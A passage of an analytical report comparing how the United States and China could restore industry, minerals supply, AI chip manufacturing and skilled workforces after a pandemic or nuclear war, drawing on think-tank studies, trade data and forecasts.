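A better guide is how China did under Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. In Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, electric power and rail equipment score "strong" on all four measures, including dependence on imports and on foreign firms. Farm machinery also does well on those two measures. High-end machine tools and robots score between mixed and weak, and aerospace is mostly weak. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* found that China tended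 to miss its goals where a few foreign firms closely guarded their know-how, as in aviation, new materials and chips. China could therefore make most of what it needed to restore farms, railways and the grid, but it has gaps in precision goods, which advanced electronics need most.

The United States bought €11.1 billion worth of machine tools in 2025, nearly twice what it made, according to VDW's *German machine tool industry leveling off*. *Mapping Industrial Strength* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, found that the country trails other high-wage economies in both making and using machine tools. China makes more than it uses, and in 2025 it overtook Germany as the largest exporter.

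But China still buys many of its best machines abroad. It imported $10.3 billion of machine tools, components and cutting tools in 2025, more than half of it from Japan and Germany, according to *International News From the Field* (2026) by the American trade association AMT. Its imports of computer controls for these machines rose 17%. The trade publication All About Industries puts the domestic share of China's high-quality computer-controlled machines at only about 20%, though Chinese state media predict 60% by 2030. In Jiemian's *From Istanbul to Shanghai, buyers chase China's machine tool boom*, engineers at a car parts supplier in Hubei say that Chinese machines can handle most daily production but that key equipment is still foreign.

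Neither country would need many new machine tools in the first years. A good one can last for decades, so workshops already hold many times the number bought in a normal year. Electronic controls and precision bearings would probably fail first. In Catastrophe B, the United States could buy replacements from Germany and Italy, while China would lose its Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers and most of its European ones. Chinese tools would be good enough for making pumps and tractors, but perhaps not for the most precise work.

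Robots could replace some missing workers in Catastrophe A. The International Federation of Robotics reports that Chinese factories installed 295,000 robots in 2024, 54% of the world total. It estimates that China installed about ten times as many as the United States in 2025. American factories still have more robots per worker. In both countries, robots need technicians, some of whom a pandemic could kill.

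### Rare earths and other minerals

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the powerful magnets in electric motors, robots and disk drives. The United States has estimated reserves of 1.9 million tonnes, enough to last about 37 years at the current rate of mining. Nearly all of that mining takes place at Mountain Pass in California.

Processing is the harder part because rare earths are so alike chemically that a plant has to dissolve the ore and pass it through hundreds of tanks of solvent to separate them. Other plants then turn the separated rare earths into metal, alloys and magnets. China does roughly 90% of the world's separation and magnet making. American companies expanded their processing in 2025, but the United States still imported 67% of the rare earth compounds and metals it used, according to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026). It imported all of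 the heavy rare earths it used, some of which keep magnets working at high temperatures. USGS's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026) lists China as the only source of terbium and holmium.

The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths* identifies yttrium and lanthanum as weak points in addition to magnets. Yttrium goes into coatings that protect gas turbine blades from heat, and oil refineries use lanthanum in catalysts that help make gasoline. A long shortage could therefore make it harder for the United States to produce electricity and fuel.

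Rare earths would probably slow an American recovery without stopping it. The quantities needed are small; the motor of a typical electric car contains only a kilogram or two of magnets. Americans could also salvage motors from wrecked cars or use heavier ones that need no rare earths. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026) calls China's own dependence on heavy rare earths from Myanmar a strategic vulnerability. But that trade crosses a land border, so it might survive a war that closed the sea lanes.

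The United States relies on imports for more than half of its use of 54 nonfuel minerals and for all of its use of 16. Among those the government classes as critical, China is the leading supplier of eight. Canada is the leading supplier of four and a major supplier of another twelve, so it would be a great help in Catastrophe B. A few gaps would remain, such as manganese, which steelmakers need and the United States buys mainly from Gabon and South Africa. The US government stockpiles 54 materials at ten sites. China, which imports much of its copper ore and nearly all of its cobalt, is adding to its reserves of both, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institute.

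### The Third Front

China has tried before to build an industrial base that could survive a war. In 1964 Mao Zedong's government feared attack by the United States, which was escalating its war in Vietnam, and by the Soviet Union, China's former ally. It began building heavy and military industry deep in the interior, in a campaign called the Third Front. The campaign covered 13 provinces, lasted until about 1980 and took about 40% of national spending on capital construction in that period, or roughly 200 billion yuan. Planners told builders to put factories near mountains, scatter them and hide them, in caves if necessary.

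Much of what they built lasted. Workers built a railway from Chengdu to Kunming with more than 400 tunnels. In southern Sichuan they built the steel city of Panzhihua, which was a state secret for decades and now has 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Consulate-General in Chengdu. Panzhihua has its own iron ore and hydropower, so it might keep working if the coast were lost. *Mianyang* (Chen, 2011) traces much of another Sichuan city's later growth to the same campaign.

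The Third Front was very expensive. Builders often started work before engineers had finished the designs, and the remote factories were hard to supply. One truck maker spread its workshops along tens of kilometers of mountain valleys in Hubei. When the government reviewed nearly 2,000 Third Front enterprises in the 1980s, it rated 48% as successful. Another 45% basically worked but suffered from poor transport, energy or equipment, and 7% had no future where they were. The economist Barry Naughton estimated in 1988 that China's industrial output was 10–15% lower than it would have been without the Third Front.

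The campaign prepared China for war but made it poorer. A country that followed the same plan today might save more of its factories in a catastrophe, but it would have less of everything else, including chips and power stations.

### The strategic hinterland

The current policy began in July 2023, when President Xi Jinping visited Sichuan and called the province a strategic hinterland for China's development. That December, the Communist Party's annual economic conference adopted the idea for the whole country. In a July 2024 resolution, the party promised to "develop China's strategic hinterland and ensure backup plans for key industries", the South China Morning Post reported. The plan centers on Sichuan and neighboring Chongqing, and the industries include chips, medical equipment, machine tools and industrial software. Officials also want factories there to be able to switch quickly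 to emergency production.

Other provinces soon joined in. In May 2025, two months after Xi visited Guizhou, the province's party chief promised to serve the national strategy, according to Dhanam's *Guizhou’s rise*. KrASIA's *Guizhou emerges as China’s backup base* (2025) lists aviation, data infrastructure and relocated factories among the investments there.

The Russian China specialist Vasily Kashin and his colleagues argue in an article on the website of the Russian International Affairs Council that China is preparing for a major war. They cite the inland relocation, new civil defense projects and a more resilient energy system, and they expect the finished system to have some resilience even to full-scale nuclear war. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation takes the argument seriously but finds it highly uncertain whether the plans will work, given China's slower growth and the failure of the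 Third Front.

If the policy has created real backup capacity, some inland plants should be able to replace coastal ones without needing parts from the coast. If it is a new label for regional development, most of the plants would have gone inland anyway.

The timing favors the second explanation. CATL agreed to build its large battery plant in the Sichuan city of Yibin in 2019, four years before Xi's visit. Xinhua's *New industrial engines in central, western China power smarter, greener future* (2026) nevertheless presents Yibin as a new center for solar panels and batteries. Laptop makers moved to Chongqing around 2010, largely for cheaper labor, and Guizhou's aircraft industry dates from the Third Front. Large factories take several years to plan and build, so few that resulted from the 2024 resolution could be running by late 2026.

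A security motive isn't new either. In 2020 the Chinese government launched a development plan for twelve western provinces and regions. An official involved told the South China Morning Post that the plan was a direct response to international uncertainty (*China launches new Go West development drive to counter post-coronavirus geopolitical risks*). Regional policy and preparation for war have overlapped for years, so they are hard to separate.

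There is little evidence that the inland plants could work alone. China has published no list of backup factories or of the coastal plants they could replace. Yibin's factories already supply ordinary customers, so they aren't idle reserves, and Chongqing's laptop plants need chips and other parts from elsewhere. The region is also too small to replace the coast. Chengdu and Chongqing together produced 5.2 trillion yuan in 2023, according to The Nation Thailand's *China’s 15th plan elevates Chengdu–Chongqing as western economic hub*. That was about 4% of the national economy.

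So far, the strategic hinterland is mostly regional policy with a security purpose added. China's actual spare capacity is ordinary overcapacity, since its industry used only about 74% of its capacity in 2025. But a surviving battery plant would be useful after a catastrophe regardless of why it was built. Because of decades of inland investment, China would keep some of almost every basic industry even if it lost its largest coastal cities.

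Distance from the coast protects factories better against a blockade or conventional missiles than against nuclear weapons. Missiles from American submarines can reach Chengdu as well as Shanghai. Mianyang, about 100 kilometers from Chengdu, is a likely target because it has China's main nuclear weapons laboratory. In Catastrophe B, many inland plants would probably survive, because the United States would spend much of its force on silos and bases. In Catastrophe C, Chengdu and Chongqing would be obvious targets, and smaller places such as Panzhihua would be more likely to survive.

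### The American interior

The United States has no comparable policy today. In 1951 President Truman's government urged companies to put new defense plants at least 10 miles from likely targets, but this had only a modest effect. Markets have done more to spread American industry. Carmakers have built plants across the South since the 1980s, and newer steel mills are in states such as Arkansas and Indiana. The country's 97 cement plants are spread across 34 states and ran their kilns at only about 70% of capacity in 2025.

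Other American industries are much easier to cripple. More than 90% of American ethylene capacity, which is used to make many plastics, is in Texas and Louisiana. Haas, the largest American machine tool builder, makes nearly all of its machines in Oxnard, California, next to a naval base. China also has large chemical plants on its coast, but it makes chemicals from coal in inland regions such as Shaanxi and Ningxia as well.

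The United States has tried to rebuild manufacturing since 2022, when Congress approved large subsidies for chips and clean energy. Spending on factory construction nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024, much of it for chip and battery plants, and tariffs later added an incentive to produce at home. There are some signs of progress. U.S. steel output rose 3% in 2025 while world output fell, and Nippon Steel, the Japanese owner of U.S. Steel, expects to invest $11 billion in American steelmaking by 2028. *Manufacturing Technology Orders Set Record in December* reports record orders for factory equipment at the end of 2025, partly because of AI-related demand.

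Total output has barely changed, though. A Federal Reserve index of manufacturing production, reproduced by USGS, was 98 in both 2021 and 2025. American machine tool output fell by 12% in 2024 and by another 6% in 2025, so many of the record orders must have gone to foreign builders. New factories take time to reach full production, so the index may rise later.

American companies remain strong in some products useful in a recovery, including large gas turbines, jet engines and industrial software. American industry used 76% of its capacity in 2025, so undamaged plants could in theory raise output by nearly a third if they had enough workers and materials. In Catastrophe A, the United States could import most of what it doesn't make. In Catastrophe B, it would have Canadian minerals and German machines, which might well make up for China's wider range of industries.

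Without foreign trade, the United States would lose that advantage in Catastrophe C. Both countries would have to repair old machines with whatever parts they could make or salvage. If the damage were similar, China would probably do this better, since it makes more kinds of parts and has workshops in more places. The repaired machines would be good enough to make plows, pumps and simple motors, but not nearly precise enough to make chips.

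## Making AI chips without foreign suppliers

Making new AI chips is the last of the three finish lines, and neither country can do it today without foreign suppliers. American designers usually design an Nvidia chip, and a Taiwanese fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) then produces it using Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and Korean memory. Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *The Global Microchip Conflict*, from the Indian think tank ORF.

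A recovering country could manage with a small fraction of today's output of AI chips. If its rival made none, even a hundred thousand a year would be a large advantage. But the country would still have to complete every step of production.

### Design and logic fabs

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with memory. Designing the logic takes years, but a company can copy the finished design files and store them anywhere. American companies make most chip design software. Deloitte expects a region without access to the newest software to fall back on older processes or develop its own tools, which would slow each new product. After a nuclear war, though, Chinese engineers would probably keep using the copies they already had, since nobody could enforce the licenses.

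Moving a chip design from one fab to another is hard. Engineers lay out each chip for one company's manufacturing process, and printing it requires dozens of patterned plates called masks. Adapting a large chip to another process usually takes a year or more, so the quickest way to restart production is to make the same chips the surviving fab made before.

In the United States, the best candidate for making AI chips is the first Arizona fab of TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest contract chipmaker. The fab started volume production in Phoenix in late 2024 and has made dies for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips since October 2025. Intel uses its newest process, 18A, in Chandler, Arizona, but mainly for its own processors. Many other American plants are unfinished. The start dates below are company plans from around the beginning of 2026, and new fabs often open late.

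| Step | Already running in the US | Announced or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | TSMC in Phoenix (4 nm); Intel in Chandler (18A) | TSMC's second Phoenix fab (3 nm, 2027) and later ones; Samsung in Taylor, Texas (2 nm) |
| Memory | Micron in Manassas, Virginia (ordinary memory) | Micron in Boise, Idaho (2027); SK Hynix in Indiana (high-bandwidth memory, 2028) |
| Advanced packaging | Intel in Rio Rancho, New Mexico | Amkor in Peoria, Arizona (2028) |

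The Semiconductor Industry Association projected that planned investments would give the United States almost 30% of world capacity for chips below 10 nm by 2032, and China 2%, according to the Taipei Times (2025). A catastrophe in late 2026 would halt much of the planned construction.

The existing logic fabs could still make a large number of AI chips. A standard wafer has room for about 60 of the largest AI dies, of which perhaps 50 would be usable. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, most of them with two such dies. Making them would take about 20,000 wafers a month, roughly the capacity of TSMC's first Phoenix fab. If that fab survived and made nothing else, it could produce about as many logic dies as Nvidia now uses worldwide. The United States would run short of memory and packaging long before it ran short of logic dies.

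SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes the country's best logic chips, which are 7 nm. (The 7 nm label refers to a generation of technology, not the size of any part of the chip.) CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts Chinese logic chip production three to five years behind TSMC. ICLE quotes an older estimate that put SMIC's 7 nm output in the low tens of thousands of wafers a month.

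SMIC also throws away more of what it makes. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Huawei's small phone dies work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of dies of 800 square millimeters would work. Huawei cut the logic dies in its AI chips from about 665 square millimeters in 2025 to about 400 in 2026. In this example, the change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%.

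Even an undamaged fab restarts slowly, because a power cut ruins the wafers being processed and can contaminate the clean rooms. Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, lost power during the February 2021 cold spell and needed about six weeks to return to normal. The March 2011 earthquake in Japan damaged a Renesas fab that made chips for cars. The fab restarted part of its production in June, after customers and suppliers had sent as many as 2,500 workers a day to help. After a nuclear war, a fab would have far fewer helpers and might wait a year or more for steady power.

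### Lithography

Lithography machines shine light through or off a mask to print a chip's pattern on a wafer. The narrowest line they can print in one exposure is roughly

width = k × λ ÷ NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k is a factor that engineers struggle to get much below 0.3. The older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV), uses light of 193 nanometers. The best DUV machines put a layer of water above the wafer to focus the light more sharply, which is why engineers call them immersion machines. They can print lines about 43 nanometers wide. The newer technology, extreme ultraviolet (EUV), uses light of 13.5 nanometers and can print lines about 12 nanometers wide.

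SMIC gets around this limit by multipatterning, or printing one layer in several exposures. Each extra exposure takes time and must align almost perfectly with the others, so output and yield both fall.

Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Each has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. The United States has EUV machines in its newest fabs and makes some of their parts. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego builds light sources, and a plant in Connecticut builds other modules. But the mirrors and the main lasers come from Germany. In Catastrophe B, American fabs could still order parts from Europe. In Catastrophe C, they could run EUV machines only until a part failed that nobody could replace or salvage, which might happen within a year or two.

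Export controls have kept EUV lithography machines out of China, but China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* explains that SMIC made its 7 nm chips with stockpiled ASML machines, not domestic ones. A proposed American law would ban companies from servicing these imported machines. Chinese fabs have prepared by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the gray market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

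A small chip industry would need very few immersion lithography machines. Making a million of Huawei's newest chips a year would take about 40,000 wafers at a 35% yield. If each wafer needed 40 immersion exposures, that would be 1.6 million exposures a year. ASML's fastest immersion machine can expose 330 wafers an hour. At half that speed, running 70% of the time, one machine could make about a million exposures a year, so two would be enough. China could strip most of its surviving machines for parts and still keep a small 7 nm line running for years, if it had the other inputs. American fabs could do the same with their own DUV machines.

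### When could China build its own machines?

The most detailed public forecast is *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote with The Substrate in June 2026. It forecasts China's progress toward large-scale commercial chip production at 7 nm on domestic DUV machines and at 5 nm or better on domestic EUV machines.

The forecasters took ASML's history as a guide and calculated

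China's date = China's starting year + (year the industry reached the milestone − its starting year)

They used two kinds of starting point. In the industry method, they counted from when each side began to develop the technology. In the product method, they matched China's best current machine to an old ASML model and counted from there. For example, they matched a Chinese 28 nm prototype from 2025 to ASML's machines of 2007. TSMC began commercial 7 nm production 11 years later, in 2018, so at the same pace China would begin in 2036.

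| Milestone | Method | China's starting year | Years added | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with domestic DUV | Industry | 2002 or 2011 | 30 or 27 | 2032–2038 |
| 7 nm with domestic DUV | Product | 2025 | 8 to 11 | 2033–2036 |
| 5 nm with domestic EUV | Industry | 2015 or 2021 | 23 | 2038–2044 |
| 5 nm with domestic EUV | Product | 2025 | 12 to 14 | 2037–2039 |

The forecasters therefore suggest starting from the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, then adjusting for China's circumstances. China could be faster than ASML because it knows which approaches worked, has hired former ASML employees, has taken foreign machines apart and has lavish state funding. It could be slower because its suppliers are weaker and because Chinese fabs have preferred ASML machines to unproven domestic ones. The method's main weakness is that it rests on one company's history.

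A month later, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-owned company had begun making immersion DUV machines, which seemed to overturn the forecast. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). ASML's shares fell by more than 7%. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted the news with a forecast "barely a month old."

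But the forecast was about mass production of chips, not the first machine deliveries. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that chipmakers were starting to test the first five machines at 28 nm. ASML delivers about 130 immersion machines in a typical year. Nobody has published the Chinese machine's speed or accuracy, and it still contains critical Japanese parts. In principle it could reach 7 nm by multipatterning, but no one has shown that it can do so reliably.

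The news justifies a small change to the forecast. The forecasters had expected a Chinese machine similar to ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2009, to appear in 2027. If the new machine is that good, it arrived a year early, and the product method's estimate for 7 nm also moves a year earlier, to between 2032 and 2035.

The Swiss bank UBS is more optimistic about DUV. Its analysts think China could make immersion machines in high volume by about 2028 to 2031, but probably won't develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The two forecasts are closer than they look, because fabs would then need more time to make large numbers of 7 nm chips with the immersion machines.

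Engineers in Shenzhen, China, completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, using some parts from old ASML machines. It can produce EUV light but has not made a working chip. The government wants it to make chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML was at a similar stage between 2006 and 2008, more than a decade before fabs used its EUV machines commercially.

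The AI Futures Project's milestone is too strict for a recovery, since a country with no other source of chips could use slow machines that lose money. Suppose the five new DUV machines worked at a tenth of the speed of ASML's best, ran 70% of the time and printed 7 nm chips at a 35% yield. With the same 40 exposures per wafer, they could produce the logic for about 600,000 Huawei chips a year, or some 300,000 H100-equivalents. The yield would probably be much lower at first, but even a quarter of that output would matter if the other side had none. The forecast is too optimistic for a recovery, however, because it assumes another decade of peacetime research and allows for foreign parts. If a catastrophe stopped work for five years, domestic EUV would probably slip well into the 2040s.

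### Other tools and materials

A wafer goes through hundreds of other steps in which machines deposit thin films, etch them away, clean the surface and check for defects. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA lead the world in these tools, though they build many of them in Asia and buy parts there. One important gap is in the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals before exposure and develop them afterward, because Tokyo Electron makes most of the world's supply. Existing machines could run for years, and American engineers could probably build a cruder version.

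China has made much more progress in other chipmaking tools than in lithography. Its fabs bought 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. The domestic share was above 40% for etching and film deposition, 25% for inspection and measurement, and 18% for lithography, where most sales were of older machines. Naura, a Chinese company, became the world's fifth-largest chip toolmaker. YMTC, a memory maker that got about half of its equipment from American suppliers before 2022, is now moving toward fabs with mostly Chinese tools.

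A Chinese tool can still contain foreign parts. In March 2026, SMIC's co-founder and the heads of several leading Chinese chip companies jointly described the country's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak." They were also arguing for more state support, so they had a reason to stress the industry's problems.

A shortage of materials could stop production sooner than a shortage of tools, because fabs use materials up. The most difficult material is photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Japanese companies make most advanced photoresist, and it usually keeps for only about six to twelve months, so neither country could stockpile enough for a long recovery. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the type that immersion machines use (James, 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*). Such small suppliers might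 still be enough if China were making only a few thousand advanced wafers a month and their photoresist worked at 7 nm.

The United States is better placed than China. It has some photoresist plants, in states such as Massachusetts and Oregon, and in Catastrophe B it could import EUV photoresist from Belgium. GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese company, opened a silicon wafer plant in Sherman, Texas, in 2025. North Carolina also has the world's main source of the very pure quartz used in crucibles for melting silicon. China supplies just over 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Though small, that share could include an item that would take a long time to replace.

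### High-bandwidth memory

A fast logic die is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory dies and connecting them to the logic die through thousands of tiny wires. Nearly all HBM comes from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix and the American company Micron.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the weakest part of the American supply chain. Micron makes its HBM mainly in Taiwan and Japan, and its Virginia plant makes ordinary memory, mostly for cars and industry. In Catastrophe B, the United States would lose its Asian supply for years and have to finish Micron's Idaho fab, which was due to make ordinary memory first. Micron's American engineers know how to design HBM, but they would need at least two or three years to produce it at home, and probably longer after an attack.

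China already makes some HBM. The country's main producer, CXMT, is three to four years behind the leaders, according to CEIAS. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026.

Memory is also the current limit on Huawei's AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, that share would reach only 6%.

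| Huawei chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, before American export controls took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

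That percentage understates what China could do alone, since Huawei can also use slower memory. The 990,000 chips that probably use Chinese memory each have about half the rated speed of an H100, so they equal roughly 500,000 H100s a year. xAI had only somewhat more than that in total at the end of 2025. But these chips still depend on Dutch machines and Japanese photoresist, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers and went back to Nvidia.

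American companies could use slower memory too. Nvidia already sells a chip without HBM that has about the same speed and memory bandwidth as the 950PR. If the Virginia plant survived, the United States might therefore be able to use its ordinary memory to make usable AI chips before it could make HBM. The plant is about 50 kilometers from Washington, D.C.

### Packaging

The last major step is packaging, in which a factory mounts the logic and memory dies on a base whose very fine wiring connects them. In early 2026, TSMC was still sending AI dies from Arizona back to Taiwan for this step. The Amkor plant is meant to start doing this work in the United States in 2028. Until then, the United States would have to rely on Intel's plant in New Mexico, which can join logic dies to HBM using a different method. Nvidia's engineers would need to redesign the package, but perhaps not the dies. The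 Intel plant is only about 25 kilometers from an air force base where the United States stores nuclear weapons.

China has large chip-packaging companies, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, and Epoch AI considers packaging one of the country's strengths. These companies have decades of experience because foreign chipmakers outsourced the work to them. Many of the most precise tools still come from abroad, such as Japanese grinders and Austrian machines that bond wafers together. China has been buying many of these tools, which would remain in the country after trade stopped. Its share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one kind of bonding machine, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

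Finished chips then go onto circuit boards. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report *Chained to China* (2025) warns about American dependence on Chinese boards. The United States still makes boards for weapons and aircraft, so it could probably make enough for a small number of AI servers.

### Which country is more exposed to a supply shock?

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. The estimate comes from input-output tables, which list how much each industry buys from every other. *Vulnerabilities in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, an OECD working paper, uses the same kind of data.

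The tables can reveal indirect dependence. A carmaker may buy few chips itself, for example, but it buys brake controllers from a company that does. The standard calculation is

x = (I − A)⁻¹ d

where d is what final customers buy, A is the amount each industry needs from every other per dollar of output, I is the identity matrix and x is the total output required. The inverse adds up the purchases at every earlier stage. Researchers can then estimate how much production depends on chips from a given country. Epoch AI modeled the loss of Taiwan's chips and a wider decoupling. China's greater exposure makes sense, because electronics are a larger part of its economy and its factories buy enormous numbers of foreign chips.

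Other studies also suggest that losing access to Taiwan would hurt China more than the United States, but by a smaller margin than Epoch AI estimates. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated that a US–China war over Taiwan would cut China's GDP by 11% in the first year and US GDP by 6.6%, a ratio of 1.7. A 2022 report for the American chip industry, which Finviz summarizes, estimated that a blockade of Taiwan could reduce Chinese output by 16% and American output by 11%, a ratio of about 1.5. Both studies include economic damage beyond the loss of chips, so their ratios aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

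Epoch AI's result is good evidence about the first economic shock, mainly in Catastrophe B, but weak evidence about which country would rebuild its chip industry first. None of these figures measures how quickly a country could make AI chips again. A country can be highly exposed because it exports many phones and laptops, and much of that business would disappear anyway in Catastrophe C. The United States depends on Taiwan for most of its AI chips, even though those chips are a small part of its economy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that a conflict there would threaten the future of the American AI industry.

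### Would a less advanced but more complete industry restart sooner?

China might recover faster because it makes its own version of almost everything needed for AI chips, even if those versions are worse. The United States makes the best version of some of these things but imports the rest. Export controls have pushed China further toward self-sufficiency. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions.

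Older chips could provide a lot of computing power on paper, but they would be far less useful in practice. In 2015 Google began running AI models on a 28 nm chip of its own design, which could do 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. About 22 of them would match an H100's theoretical 8-bit speed, using a little over twice the electricity. By a rough calculation, a fab making 10,000 wafers of such chips a month could produce the equivalent of around 800,000 H100s a year by this measure, almost as much as Huawei's total output in 2026. But Google's chip could run models but not train them, and it would take about a hundred to match an H100's memory bandwidth. Engineers would need to design a better chip for the same process, which could take several years.

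The United States could also fall back on chips made with older processes. The American company Groq designed an AI chip that GlobalFoundries made in upstate New York with a 14 nm process, which doesn't require EUV machines. The chip needs no HBM, so it doesn't depend on Korean memory, but each one stores so little data that running one large model takes hundreds of them.

At first, having a surviving fab would matter more than having a complete domestic industry. A working fab already has its machines, wherever they came from, and can take parts from other fabs. Salvaged parts would run out after perhaps three to ten years, and a country that could build its own chipmaking tools would then have a growing advantage. China would probably have that advantage in 28 nm chips, once it had replaced the Japanese parts in its lithography machines. It has no such advantage at 7 nm, where its production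 depends almost as heavily on foreign technology as American production does.

In Catastrophe A, the United States could probably buy large numbers of chips from Taiwan again within a year or two. China would go back to making a few percent of Nvidia's output, unless foreign governments relaxed their export controls.

In Catastrophe B, the United States would probably be first to make advanced AI chips again if either of the Arizona fabs survived, since Europe could supply photoresist and lithography parts. Memory and packaging would still delay production, perhaps until three to five years after the war. China already makes its own memory and could restart in a similar time if SMIC's advanced fabs survived, but many of them are in Shanghai, and the United States would have many more warheads. If no advanced fab survived in either country, both would have to start with older chips, and the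 American lead would be small or nonexistent.

In Catastrophe C, new AI chips would probably be at least a decade away in both countries. China would have a slight advantage because it has more fabs for older chips, some in inland cities such as Wuhan and Xi'an, and more companies that make chipmaking tools. That advantage would disappear if the war killed most of the engineers who know how to use the fabs and tools.

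## Population, skilled workers and AI researchers

China has four times as many people as the United States, but the pace of recovery would also depend on who survived and what skills they had. Simple machines need people to run and repair them, and advanced chips need specialists who take many years to train.

### Two aging countries

The population and age figures in the table are UN projections for July 2026, from Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*. Fertility and life expectancy come from Montoya, Atkinson and colleagues' *Population, Power, and Security*, and the working-age totals come from Weinberg's *China has a major working-age population advantage through at least 2075*.

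| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 349 million | 1.41 billion |
| Median age | 38.7 | 40.6 |
| Under 15 | 17% | 15% |
| Aged 15 to 64 | 64% | 70% |
| 65 or older | 19% | 15% |
| Births per woman, 2023 | 1.62 | 0.99 |
| Life expectancy | 79.3 years | 78 years |
| Working-age people now | 223 million | 983 million |
| Working-age people in 2050 | 232 million | 745 million |

A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself without immigration. Chinese births fell from 14.7 million in 2019 to 7.9 million in 2025, according to BOFIT's *China’s birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026). The UN made its projections in 2024, before the latest drop, so its 2050 figure for China may be too high. Its American figure depends on immigration, which a catastrophe could stop. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects that American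 deaths will exceed births from 2030.

These trends move slowly compared with the time a recovery would take. Everyone who will be of working age in 2040 is already alive. China's population aged 16 to 59 shrank by less than 1% in 2025, and the government is raising some of the world's lowest retirement ages. RAND's *China's Retirement Reform and the 2035 Statutory Working-Age Window* (2026) estimates that the higher retirement ages will keep the number of people below retirement age roughly flat until the mid-2030s. Even in 2050, China would have more than three times as many working-age people as the United States.

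### How each catastrophe would change the population

Catastrophe A kills one person in ten, but its economic effect depends on their ages. A common measure is the dependency ratio:

dependency ratio = 100 × (people under 15 + people 65 or older) ÷ people aged 15 to 64

The next table applies it to three pandemics with the same death toll.

| Who dies | US workforce lost | US dependency ratio | Chinese workforce lost | Chinese dependency ratio |
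|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (2026) | 0% | 56 | 0% | 43 |
| Only people 65 or older | 0% | 40 | 0% | 28 |
| All ages equally | 10% | 56 | 10% | 43 |
| Only people aged 15 to 64 | 16% | 66 | 14% | 50 |

COVID-19 mainly killed old people, while the 1918 influenza killed an unusually high number of young adults. If a pandemic killed only working-age people, China would still have fewer dependents per worker than the United States has today. A pandemic that killed only old people would leave each worker with fewer people to support, but it would also kill some of the most experienced engineers and many grandparents who look after children.

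Nuclear weapons would disproportionately kill city dwellers. China's cities hold 952 million people and its countryside 453 million, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026). Rural Chinese people are older on average, and most graduates live in cities, so the survivors would be older and less educated than the population is now. But about 272 million people in China have at least a junior college education, compared with roughly 115 million Americans with an equivalent degree. Even if half of the Chinese graduates and none of the American graduates died, China would still have more.

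### Health and rural skills

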